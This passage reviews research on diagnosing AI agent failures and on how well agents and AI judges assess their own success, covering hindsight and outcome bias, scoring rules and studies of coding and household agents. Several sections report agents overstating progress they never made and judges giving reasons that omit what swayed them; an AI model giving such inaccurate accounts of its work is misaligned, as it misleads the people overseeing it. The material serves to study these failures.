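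Some failures have several causes. If the warehouse robot reads the wrong address and its battery is also too low for the trip, correcting the address alone would not get the parcel delivered. Zhang and colleagues handle this by assuming that the later steps are also carried out correctly, but then the replay changes more than one thing. *ASCon* (2026) instead allows several faulty agents in one run, each with its own steps and types of error. A wrong answer at the end may also result from a mistake made much earlier, so *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the final symptom from the decisive step.

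Chance also complicates the test, because language models can respond differently each time they run. A system may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody corrects anything. If it succeeds in 50 percent of reruns with the suspect step corrected and 45 percent without the correction, that step explains very little of the original failure. A convincing test therefore needs multiple reruns both with and without the correction.

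### Can an agent explain its own failure?

Asking the agent what went wrong takes much less effort. A language-model agent will usually give a fluent answer, but it generates that answer as new text after the run, and the answer may not match the process that led to the mistake.

The evidence on how far to trust an agent's account of its own failure is indirect. In the main TraceElephant tests, the model looking for the cause was given the correct answer to the failed task. When the researchers withheld that answer, accuracy with the full record fell to 59.1 percent for identifying the responsible agent and 26.1 percent for identifying the faulty step. An agent explaining its own failure often lacks the correct answer too. If it did no better than these models, it would name the wrong step about three times in four.

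Stated reasons can also leave out what influenced a decision. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested AI judges by attaching irrelevant labels to the responses they were comparing. On a set of creative writing, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 16 percent in favour of responses dated 2025 over those dated 1950, a bias described in the paper's full title as "unacknowledged". An agent that chose badly because of a misleading label might likewise give a sensible reason that didn't mention the label.

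An agent's account is therefore best treated as a suggestion about where to look. If the agent blames a missing file, the log will show whether a tool returned an error, and a rerun with the file in place will show whether its absence mattered. Log entries made during the run are better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. Frasca and colleagues' robot checks the conditions for each action before starting it, for example that its arms are down before it dances. A failed check in the record shows what the software detected at the time, although a faulty sensor could have made that reading wrong.

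### How knowing the result distorts the review

People who review a failed run usually know that it failed, which can make the failure look more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account, while each of four other groups also read that a particular outcome had occurred.

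Students rated every reported outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened. In one sample, students who were told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34 percent, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 percent. Across all the events, the average rise was 10.8 percentage points.

That rise may be justified. If the manager learns that a delivery failed, the forecast for similar deliveries should fall, as in the Beta example. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. If they had done this perfectly, there would have been no rise, but the rise was 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than before. Another 94 students guessed other students' estimates, and those who knew an outcome gave it 8.7 points more than those who didn't.

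Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, against 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkas had won. An engineer who knows that the robot hit a pallet may likewise see a brief flicker in the camera data as an obvious warning, even if the same flicker appears in hundreds of successful runs. Comparing the failed run with successful ones would show whether the flicker also occurs when the robot succeeds.

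The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), with 890 participants, found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. The atlas counts a 2024 work by Pinto as another failed replication, but it may not be independent of Seda's, since both test for a link with depressive symptoms and report the main result in almost the same words.

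### Judging the decision by the result

A run can fail even after a good decision or a good forecast. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision lower because it turned out badly, even when the reviewer knows exactly what the risks were.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical cases. In one, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients but would relieve this patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the quality of the decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier ratings, which probably made the effect smaller.

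Later studies avoided this by showing each participant only one version. In Aiyer, Kam and colleagues' *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), 692 people rated the heart operation. Ratings of the doctor's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77. The bias appeared even among the 44 participants who agreed that outcomes shouldn't count, although that group is too small for a precise estimate.

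*Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated the test with more than 2,000 people. The operation that succeeded carried an 8 percent risk of death and the one that failed only 2 percent, so the failed operation was the safer choice. People still rated the decision higher after the success, 1.66 against 0.88. Outcome bias may not extend to every kind of judgement, though. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm a related effect on how ethical people think a decision is.

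Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is a reasonable clue to a bad decision if the decision-maker knew things that the reviewer doesn't. In their experiments the students had all the relevant information, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Likewise, if the log records everything the robot had detected when it chose its route, an engineer can judge the choice from the log alone, preferably before learning how the run ended. If the log is incomplete, the result is useful evidence about what is missing.

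### Do AI judges have the same biases?

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) ran a test similar to Fischhoff's on current models, using 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. The models estimated the probability of an outcome without knowing what had happened, and again after learning that it had occurred, which they were told to disregard.

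GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates after they learned the outcome. With much the same instruction, the estimates of Fischhoff's students had shifted upwards by 9.2 points. Jhang does not identify a cause for the downward shift, and warns that the models may have seen the situations, which are public, in training.

The result also depends on how the question is asked. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, the estimates were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for one setting of Gemini. Asking that Gemini setting for five weighted estimates instead of one raised its shift by 4.5 points. Jhang also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found signs of hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines. A developer who uses an AI judge to review failed runs would need to test it with the instructions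 and kind of logs it will use in practice.

There is less evidence for outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a bias, in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct. This is a related fault, but it doesn't involve luck. A researcher could easily adapt Baron and Hershey's design to test for outcome bias by giving two fresh copies of a judge the same complete log up to the moment of decision, telling one that the run succeeded and the other that it failed, and comparing their ratings of the decision.

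## Should a later assessment be more accurate than an earlier one?

An assessor at the end of a run can know everything the dispatcher knew at the start, plus what has happened since. A later assessment should therefore be more accurate on average, if the later assessor has all the earlier information and uses it correctly. This is hard to check against records because the question and the set of runs both tend to change between the earlier and later assessments.

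### What extra information does for a forecast

Suppose a forecaster states a probability *q* for runs of which a share *p* succeed. The expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from chance, and no choice of *q* can remove it. The term (*q* − *p*)² penalizes stating anything other than *p*, so forecasters expect their best Brier score when they state the probability they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*.

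Suppose half the warehouse's routes are easy, with a 95 percent success rate, and half are hard, with a 45 percent success rate. The overall rate is 70 percent.

| Forecaster | Easy route | Hard route | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell the routes apart | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Knows the type of route | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.1475 |
| Later reviewer who is too confident | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

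The forecaster who says 0.70 every time is perfectly calibrated, but is 0.25 away from the true rate on every route, which adds a penalty of 0.25², or 0.0625, to the score. Learning the type of route removes that penalty and lowers the score from 0.21 to 0.1475.

The same reasoning covers any new information. The information divides the runs into groups, and an informed assessor forecasts each group's success rate. An assessor who keeps the old forecast has a worse expected score in each group by the squared gap between that forecast and the group's success rate. Since a squared gap can't be negative, the informed forecast can't have a worse expected score. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove this for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one where only the true probability gets the best expected score. The two forecasts have the same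 expected score only if the new information never changes the forecast. Learning the colour of the parcel, for example, probably wouldn't change the robot's chances. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) makes the more general point that extra variables help only so far as they carry information about the outcome.

The proof assumes that the assessor calculates the new probabilities correctly. The reviewer in the last row may have read the whole log and know every route, but saying 0.90 each time adds a penalty of 0.2², or 0.04, to the 0.21, so repeating the uninformed forecast would have given a better score.

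The result also holds only on average. When the robot succeeds on a hard route or fails on an easy one, which happens in a quarter of all runs, the informed forecast scores worse than the uninformed one. Over ten runs, the informed forecast would still score worse overall about one time in six. A small trial in which the later assessment does worse is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong with that assessment.

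### What it does for a decision

Better forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. Suppose a warehouse earns $10 when its robot delivers a parcel on time and loses $10 when the robot is late, while a person can carry the parcel for a sure profit of $2. A manager who knows only the robot's overall success rate expects $4 per delivery and always sends the robot. A manager who knows the route expects the robot to earn $9 on an easy one and lose $1 on a hard one, so he gives the hard routes to the person. The average profit rises from $4 to $5.50. But if the person cost so much that carrying a parcel lost $3, the robot would be the better choice on both routes, and knowing the route wouldn't increase profit.

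The philosopher and statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent expects to do at least as well by making an observation and then choosing as by choosing straight away, provided the observation takes no time, money or effort. An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each possible result, instead of a single action for all of them. It can't expect to do worse, because it could still pick the same action every time. It expects to do strictly better unless some single action is best whatever the result.

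*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson asked why a probability based on more evidence is preferable, since the one based on less isn't a mistake. The chance that a face-down card is a jack, queen or king is 3 in 13. If the card has a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, the chance is 1 in 5. Each figure is right given the evidence behind it. Like Good, Hosiasson answered that people who bet using the second figure can expect to gain at least as much as those who use the first.

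Good's theorem has conditions that machines may not meet. Looking must be free, which it isn't for a robot that uses up delivery time whenever it reassesses itself. Looking also must not change the outcome, as it would if the robot had to stop in a busy aisle to get a better view. And the agent must have definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a robot that puts its chances of success somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, at least under the plausible existing rules for how such agents should decide.

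### Later evidence is not always more evidence

These results compare an assessor with the same assessor after learning something extra, but a later reviewer is often a different person or program with different evidence. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines one source of evidence as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using it can match any expected loss achievable with the other. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, this is equivalent to being able to reproduce the weaker signal by adding random noise to the stronger one. A complete log meets this condition relative to any part of the log. In many other pairs of sources, neither meets it relative to the other.

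The camera at the drop-off point, for example, accepts 95 percent of good deliveries and 20 percent of bad ones. If 70 percent of deliveries are good, an accepted one has a 92 percent chance of being good and a rejected one 13 percent. Forecasts based on the camera alone have an expected Brier score of 0.086, much better than the 0.1475 for forecasts based on the route. Suppose, though, that the manager will ship a parcel without a manual check only if the chance that it arrived properly is at least 93 percent. Even a delivery the camera accepts falls short of that threshold, whereas one on an easy route meets it. For this decision, the dispatcher's knowledge before the run is more useful than the camera's result after it, and a reviewer who gets only the camera's result can't identify the parcels that meet the threshold.

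### Different questions, different runs

Even with the same assessor throughout, the scores may not be comparable, because people may ask for a forecast at the start, a progress report halfway through and a verdict at the end. A robot that accurately reports its position at second 30 has answered an easier question than the forecast it was asked for at the start. If the question is how foreseeable a failure was, hindsight bias can even make the later answer less accurate. A fair comparison would require asking the same question at all three times, such as whether the parcel arrives within 60 seconds of the start.

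The set of runs being assessed also changes, because some end early. Suppose 30 of 100 runs fail, 20 of them in the first half. Of the 80 runs still going at halfway, 70 will succeed. A robot that estimated its chance of success at 0.70 at the start should now estimate it at 0.875, even if its only new information is that it is still running. This rise is not overconfidence, but the average over all 100 runs should stay at 0.70, because the chance of success fell to zero in the 20 that failed, and 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.70. When forecasts use information correctly, the later ones always average to the earlier one.

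Early failures can make a later forecast look much better than it is. The robot's expected Brier score was 0.21 over all 100 runs, and its halfway forecasts score 0.109 over the 80 runs that had not yet failed. But the original forecast of 0.70 would have scored 0.14 on those same 80 runs. So about 0.07 of the improvement comes from leaving out the early failures, and only 0.03 from updating the forecast.

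The effect on discrimination can be the opposite. In the two-route example, forecasts based on route type have an AUROC of 0.80 over all runs. If all the early failures happen on hard routes, the same forecasts have an AUROC of only 0.71 among the surviving runs, because the failures that were easiest to predict are gone. An evaluator can avoid both distortions by scoring the early and late forecasts on the same runs.

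### People's confidence before and after a task

Psychologists have compared the timings directly by asking people to rate their confidence before and after the same task. In *Metacognition about the past and future*, Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016) showed people two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and asked which held more. The researchers set the difficulty for each person before the 200 trials, aiming for 71 percent correct, and kept it constant throughout. After every trial, participants estimated the probability that they had been right. Before seeing the dots on every fifth trial, they also estimated the probability that they would be right. They never learned whether their answers were correct.

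Under the payment rule, a person who stated a probability *p* when the true chance was *s* could expect to earn 2*ps* − *p*² points. This is highest when *p* equals *s*, so the rule was proper.

Among the 39 people in the analysis, ratings given afterwards distinguished right from wrong answers much better than predictions did, and the predictions' AUROC was no different from chance. Every trial was equally hard, so people had almost no way to predict which ones they would get right. Their best strategy was to give their average success rate every time, which can't beat chance on AUROC. The result therefore doesn't show that people are bad at predicting their own performance. The researchers excluded four people because their predictions hardly varied, although that was close to the best strategy.

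Calibration, a fairer test here, was also significantly better afterwards. Sample size may explain part of the gap, since each person gave 40 predictions but 160 later ratings, and small samples tend to inflate calibration error. But Fleming and colleagues also found that people's predictions followed their confidence on the last few trials when they should have relied on long experience. Overconfidence did not differ significantly between the two timings, and people who were more overconfident beforehand tended to be more overconfident afterwards (a correlation of 0.43). More information about a trial helped people tell their right answers from their wrong ones but did not noticeably reduce their overconfidence.

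Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, had 26 people look for a target among six striped patches in 600 trials each. Some confidence ratings covered a single trial and others a set of five. The researchers examined separately whether confident people do better than unconfident ones and whether a person does better when feeling more confident than usual, two effects that a simple correlation combines. The table shows the second effect as the factor by which the odds of a correct answer rose with each standard deviation of confidence.

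| Rating covers | Given before | Given after |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | 1.075 (not significant) | 1.82 |
| Five trials | 1.035 (not significant) | 1.28 |

More confident people did better on average, at both timings. So a person's prediction carried some information about their general ability but little or none about the next trial. These participants were underconfident throughout, unlike those in the dots study. The scales may partly explain the difference. This one started at 0 percent, even though guessing on a yes-or-no task gets half the answers right, while the scale in the dots study started at 50 percent.

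People may judge their performance better after a task because they have seen the problem, or because they have answered it. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, tried to separate these explanations. Participants worked on an anagram for 20 seconds, saw a word flash up and said whether it was the solution. One group rated their confidence after answering, another after seeing the word but before answering, and a third before seeing the word. With each step up a four-point confidence scale, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.9 in the group that had answered, 1.5 in the group that had only seen the word and 1.3 in the group that had done neither. This suggests that answering gives people information, perhaps through how quickly or easily the answer came. But the evidence is thin. The difference between the first two groups only just reached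 significance on a one-sided test, and the analysis covered 86 people after excluding those who did poorly on the anagrams.

Other researchers have asked for a single estimate of the score on a whole test. Erickson and Heit (2015), in *Metacognition and confidence*, gave school pupils and undergraduates tests in biology, literature and mathematics. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, used a trivia quiz and a game of guessing what sketches showed. The table gives average scores as percentages.

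| Test | Predicted | Actual | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| School tests (40 pupils) | 61.7 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| College tests (46 students) | 51.3 | 40.4 | 36.0 |
| Sketches (164 people) | 65.5 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| Trivia (110 people) | 50.7 | 52.4 | 44.0 |

The average estimate moved closer to the truth on the first three tests and further away on the fourth. Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so Cash and colleagues also measured how far each person's estimate was from their score. On the sketches, the typical error fell from 2.95 to 2.36 out of 20. On the trivia, it went from 3.51 to 3.72 out of 22, which was not a significant change. The trivia questions were obscure and had two possible answers, so guessing every answer would give an expected score of 50 percent. After the quiz, people estimated that they had scored less than that, presumably because they had noticed how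 little they knew but hadn't allowed for lucky guesses. The chatbots that took the same tests often estimated their scores less accurately afterwards than before.

Erickson and Heit argue that, for students, the less accurate predictions are still the ones that matter. Students use their predictions to decide how much to study and whether to go to class. An estimate made after the test may be more accurate, but it comes too late to improve the score.

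## How well do AI agents judge themselves before, during and after a task?

By 2022 researchers were asking language models to judge themselves both before and after a task. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the probability that they could answer a question, called P(IK) for "I know". They also showed a model several of its own answers and asked for the probability that a particular one was correct, called P(True). Accuracy was higher when they counted only the questions where a sampled answer had a P(True) above 0.5. The model estimates P(IK) before answering and P(True) afterwards, but both concern a single question. Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", for tasks that take many steps. An agent that fixes a bug has to find the cause, edit several files and avoid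 breaking anything else, so its success depends on much more than knowing a fact.

### Coding agents

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted them. Another copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success, with different evidence at each stage:

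- Before the task, it read the bug report and could search the code, but it couldn't change or run anything.
- During the task, it read the record of the work so far, at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the total number of steps.
- After the task, it read the bug report and the proposed repair and could search the altered code, but it had no test results.

The checkpoints during the task are possible only in a study, since nobody knows that a run is half finished until it has ended.

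The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets. The last row comes from a second kind of review, in which the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| At 25% of steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
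| At 50% of steps | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| At 75% of steps | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, search for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Before and after the task, all three models were far too confident. In ordinary reviews, their average estimates of the chance of success were 61 to 77 percent, but the work succeeded only 22 to 35 percent of the time. The models also mostly erred by overestimating. Across all methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed repairs were at least 70 percent, while only 11 percent of those for successful repairs were below 30 percent.

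The agents' unadjusted estimates from before and after the task were less accurate than a constant guess of 50 percent. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, while guessing 50 percent every time would score 0.25 (lower is better).

For all three models, estimates made before the task separated successes from failures slightly better than those made in the ordinary review afterwards, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. For GPT, the 95 percent interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after. For Claude, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Kaddour and colleagues say that none of the differences is significant, but find it suggestive that all three are in the same direction. If timing made no difference, the earlier estimates would be better for all three models one time in eight, assuming the models' results were independent. They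 weren't, because the models worked on the same tasks.

A reviewer who made proper use of the extra evidence should do at least as well as the forecaster. If the gap is real, reading the repair made the judgement worse. The researchers suspect that a tidy repair reassures the reviewer, who then thinks less about what makes the task hard. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster gave the agent a 45 percent chance of success because it would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer saw a plausible repair and gave it 82 percent, but the repair failed. The researchers picked this case to illustrate their explanation, so it can't confirm that the explanation is right.

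### Doubt in the middle of a task

Confidence fell during 71 percent of GPT's runs and 97 percent of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The drop did little to distinguish runs that would fail from runs that would succeed, as the average confidence of the two groups stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in the runs that succeeded and 38 in those that failed.

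The falling estimates improved calibration for a while, because they started too high and moved towards the true success rate. GPT's ECE dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, while its AUROC stayed near chance. Claude's average estimate fell past the true rate of 27 percent and ended ten points below it. Gemini may be an exception to the finding that the doubt was uninformative, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. But only 22 of its runs succeeded, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

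Claude's average estimated chance of success fell from 64 percent before the task to 17 percent at the last checkpoint, then rose to 61 percent in the review. If Claude had used the evidence correctly at each stage, its average over the same 100 tasks would have stayed about the same. The average probably fell because half-finished work looks doubtful, then rose because finished work looks convincing whether or not it works.

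### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

The review that searched for bugs used the same evidence as the ordinary one and differed only in its instructions. It lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, because the reviewer took nearly twice as many steps.

A reviewer can become better calibrated without getting better at telling which repairs worked. If most repairs fail, lowering every estimate by ten points brings the average closer to the actual success rate but doesn't change the ranking. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the new instructions lowered the estimates for repairs that worked and for repairs that didn't.

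| | Drop for successful repairs | Drop for failed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT's estimates shifted uniformly, and a simple statistical correction of its ordinary reviews gave better calibration. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failed repairs than for successful ones, as they would if the reviewer were finding real bugs. The search for bugs may therefore have helped these two models, but neither difference is significant (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09), and confirming a benefit would take a larger sample.

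Models may also be overconfident because they favour their own work. To test this, the researchers had GPT and Gemini each review 25 repairs by both models. Both reviewers preferred GPT's repairs, which did succeed more often in the study as a whole, so GPT's higher scores for its own work may not reflect favouritism. On average, GPT gave its own repairs a 74 percent chance of success and Gemini's 51 percent, while Gemini gave its own 72 percent and GPT's 91 percent. Both were overconfident about their own and each other's work.

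### Household agents

Yang and colleagues tested eight newer models on 100 simulated household tasks, from waving a hand to cleaning a stain and then sitting down. In each round, the agent received a picture of the view in front of it, a text description of the visible objects, and a history of its actions and earlier reports. It then assessed the situation and chose an action. It had two or three rounds for the simplest tasks and 15 for the hardest.

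The simulator sometimes interfered with an action without notifying the agent. A held object might fall to the floor, a walk might stop short, or the lights might come back on after the agent had turned them off. About half of the 800 runs had at least one such disturbance, so an agent that assumed its actions had worked would often be wrong. It usually had to look at the room to find out whether an action had worked.

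In each report on the outcome, the agent listed the requirements it expected to meet or believed it had met, and gave a probability that the list was exactly right. A report counted as wrong if it left out or added even one requirement. After the task, the agent reviewed its own run using the final view of the room and the full history.

These verdicts were more accurate than the forecasts for all eight models. Before the task, the models generally predicted that they would meet nearly every requirement. Their estimates fell during the run, but at the end most models still overestimated how many requirements they had met. The next table compares the models' confidence in their forecasts and verdicts.

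| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
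| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Calibration error fell for every model, though barely for Terra, and Gemini's and DeepSeek's verdicts were still badly calibrated. Discrimination rose for five models and fell for Luna, Gemini and MiMo. With 100 tasks per model, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04 or 0.05, so most of these changes in discrimination could be due to chance. Knowing how the run had gone clearly helped the models describe it correctly, but it helped them much less in recognising which of their accounts were wrong.

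### Progress that never happened

The agents' forecasts of the outcome improved, but their reports of current progress got worse. Late in the run, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that progress is easier to judge at the start, when an agent has usually met none of the requirements and can be right by reporting no progress. Later, some requirements hold and others don't, so the agent has to check each one, including those it met earlier that may no longer hold.

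The agents were poor at detecting such losses. When DeepSeek picked up a mop, it correctly reported progress with 99 percent confidence. The mop then fell, and DeepSeek reported that nothing had changed, again with 99 percent confidence. It had detected that the mopping failed but not that it no longer held the mop. In another run, an agent dropped a piece of bread and inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, which was in plain view on the floor.

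Agents also reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the eight models in the test, sort these errors by cause. For Luna, 71 percent came from acting on the wrong object, such as eating an aubergine when the task called for bread. For Terra, more than half came from actions on the right object that didn't meet the requirement. Because a model did the sorting, the shares may be a little off.

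A false report of progress can also make the forecast of the outcome less accurate. The agents changed the content of their forecasts in only one out of eight consecutive reports, and those changes generally made the forecasts much more accurate. But when a change coincided with a false report of progress, expected completion rose by an average of 31 points and forecast accuracy fell by 27. When the forecast stayed the same, confidence in it rose after both true and false reports, but less after false ones.

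Within a single run, every model's confidence tracked current progress better than it tracked the effect of the last action. Depending on the model, AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.95 for current progress and from 0.50 to 0.82 for the effect of the last action. A supervisor who wants to know whether an action worked would therefore do better to check the room than to rely on the agent's confidence.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

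The coding agents' judgments were slightly worse after the work and the household agents' judgments were clearly better, but the studies measured different things. Kaddour and colleagues asked for a probability of success and measured how well it ranked successes above failures. Yang and colleagues asked for a list of requirements and checked whether it was correct.

Suppose a household agent has to wash its face and eat some bread, and it never finds the bread. If it predicted that it would meet both requirements and later reports that it met only the first, its account has gone from wrong to right. But if it was 90 percent confident both times, its confidence doesn't help distinguish the correct report from the incorrect one. On AUROC, which both studies measured, the household agents gained only about 0.02 on average. Even this comparison is loose, because the household figures measure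 how well confidence ranks correct reports above incorrect ones, and the reports themselves changed between the start and the end.

The outcome was also easier to see in the simulated home. An agent can see the bread on the floor, and the text description gives the state of each visible object. A faulty repair may look just like a good one until someone runs the tests, which the reviewers in the coding study couldn't do. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found a similar weakness in data analysis, where a result gives few clues to how reliable it is. A supervising agent read finished analyses and estimated how often a repeat with slightly different choices would reach a more positive conclusion. When the data contained a real effect, its estimates correlated at 0.34 with what happened in repeated analyses. The correlation was 0.18 when there was no effect to find, which is when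 a warning would have been most useful.

Having to list the requirements may also help, since it makes the agent check each one. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a method that breaks the claim that a task succeeded into smaller claims, estimates confidence in each from the record of the run, and combines the results. This gave substantially better calibration than asking for a single confidence estimate.

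Forecasts made before the start were much better for the household tasks, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87, than for the coding agents, with 0.53 to 0.64. The mix of tasks probably explains the gap. The household test includes both waving and multi-step cleaning, which obviously differ in difficulty, while the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are all hard.

The assessors also differed. Each household agent reviewed its own run with the whole history, while the coding reviewer was a fresh copy that saw the repair but not the work that led to it. The household models were also newer, which may explain part of the improvement. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

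### A larger test of coding agents

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic work on 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the benchmark. That is five times as many tasks as in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The agent doing the work estimated its own chance of success after each use of a tool and again after submitting its repair. The researchers told it they would grade the accuracy of its estimates, not its success, but every model was still overconfident.

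Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know each problem. For four of the ten models, the estimate after submission was significantly better at distinguishing successes from failures than the one after the first step. These were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The other six showed no significant improvement. The agents gave their first estimate after using a tool once, so they had already seen a little of the problem.

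During the run, discrimination mostly improved step by step in OpenAI's models, but in Anthropic's Sonnet models it rose early and later fell below where it started. The Sonnet models quickly became confident about the problems they went on to solve, which separated successes from failures. Then their confidence gradually rose on the problems they would fail too, and the separation shrank. Several of the Sonnet models recovered some of that separation when they reflected on the finished repair.

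The Sonnet models therefore grew more confident during the work, whereas confidence fell in the later study by Kaddour and colleagues. This may be because the later study used a separate copy of the model and told it to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent in the middle of its own work. The models and tasks also differed. Whatever the reason, a rise or fall in an agent's confidence is a poor guide to how the task is going unless someone has checked it in the same set-up.

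### Turning a forecast into a decision

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues studied how models use their forecasts. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each to write a short program, and the model could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The researchers chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them. On average, accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn $0.50 per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the researchers told the model whether it had succeeded.

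All the models remained overconfident, even those that had just failed half their contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not.

Declining more work helps a model only if it can already rank problems, to some extent, by how likely it is to solve them. If it declines half the contracts at random, it still fails half of the rest and its expected profit is still zero. If it declines the half it is least sure of and solves 65 percent of the rest, it earns on average 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or $0.15 per contract offered. Sonnet 3.5 could rank the problems to some extent from the start, but it had been too optimistic to use that ability.

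The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. They were risk-averse and accepted contracts above a fairly consistent threshold, so a small drop in confidence could lead to many more refusals. Their losses came mainly from stating probabilities that were too high. The match between stated probabilities and choices is some evidence that the probabilities reflect what drives the models' decisions, although in this test the model had to give both in the same reply.

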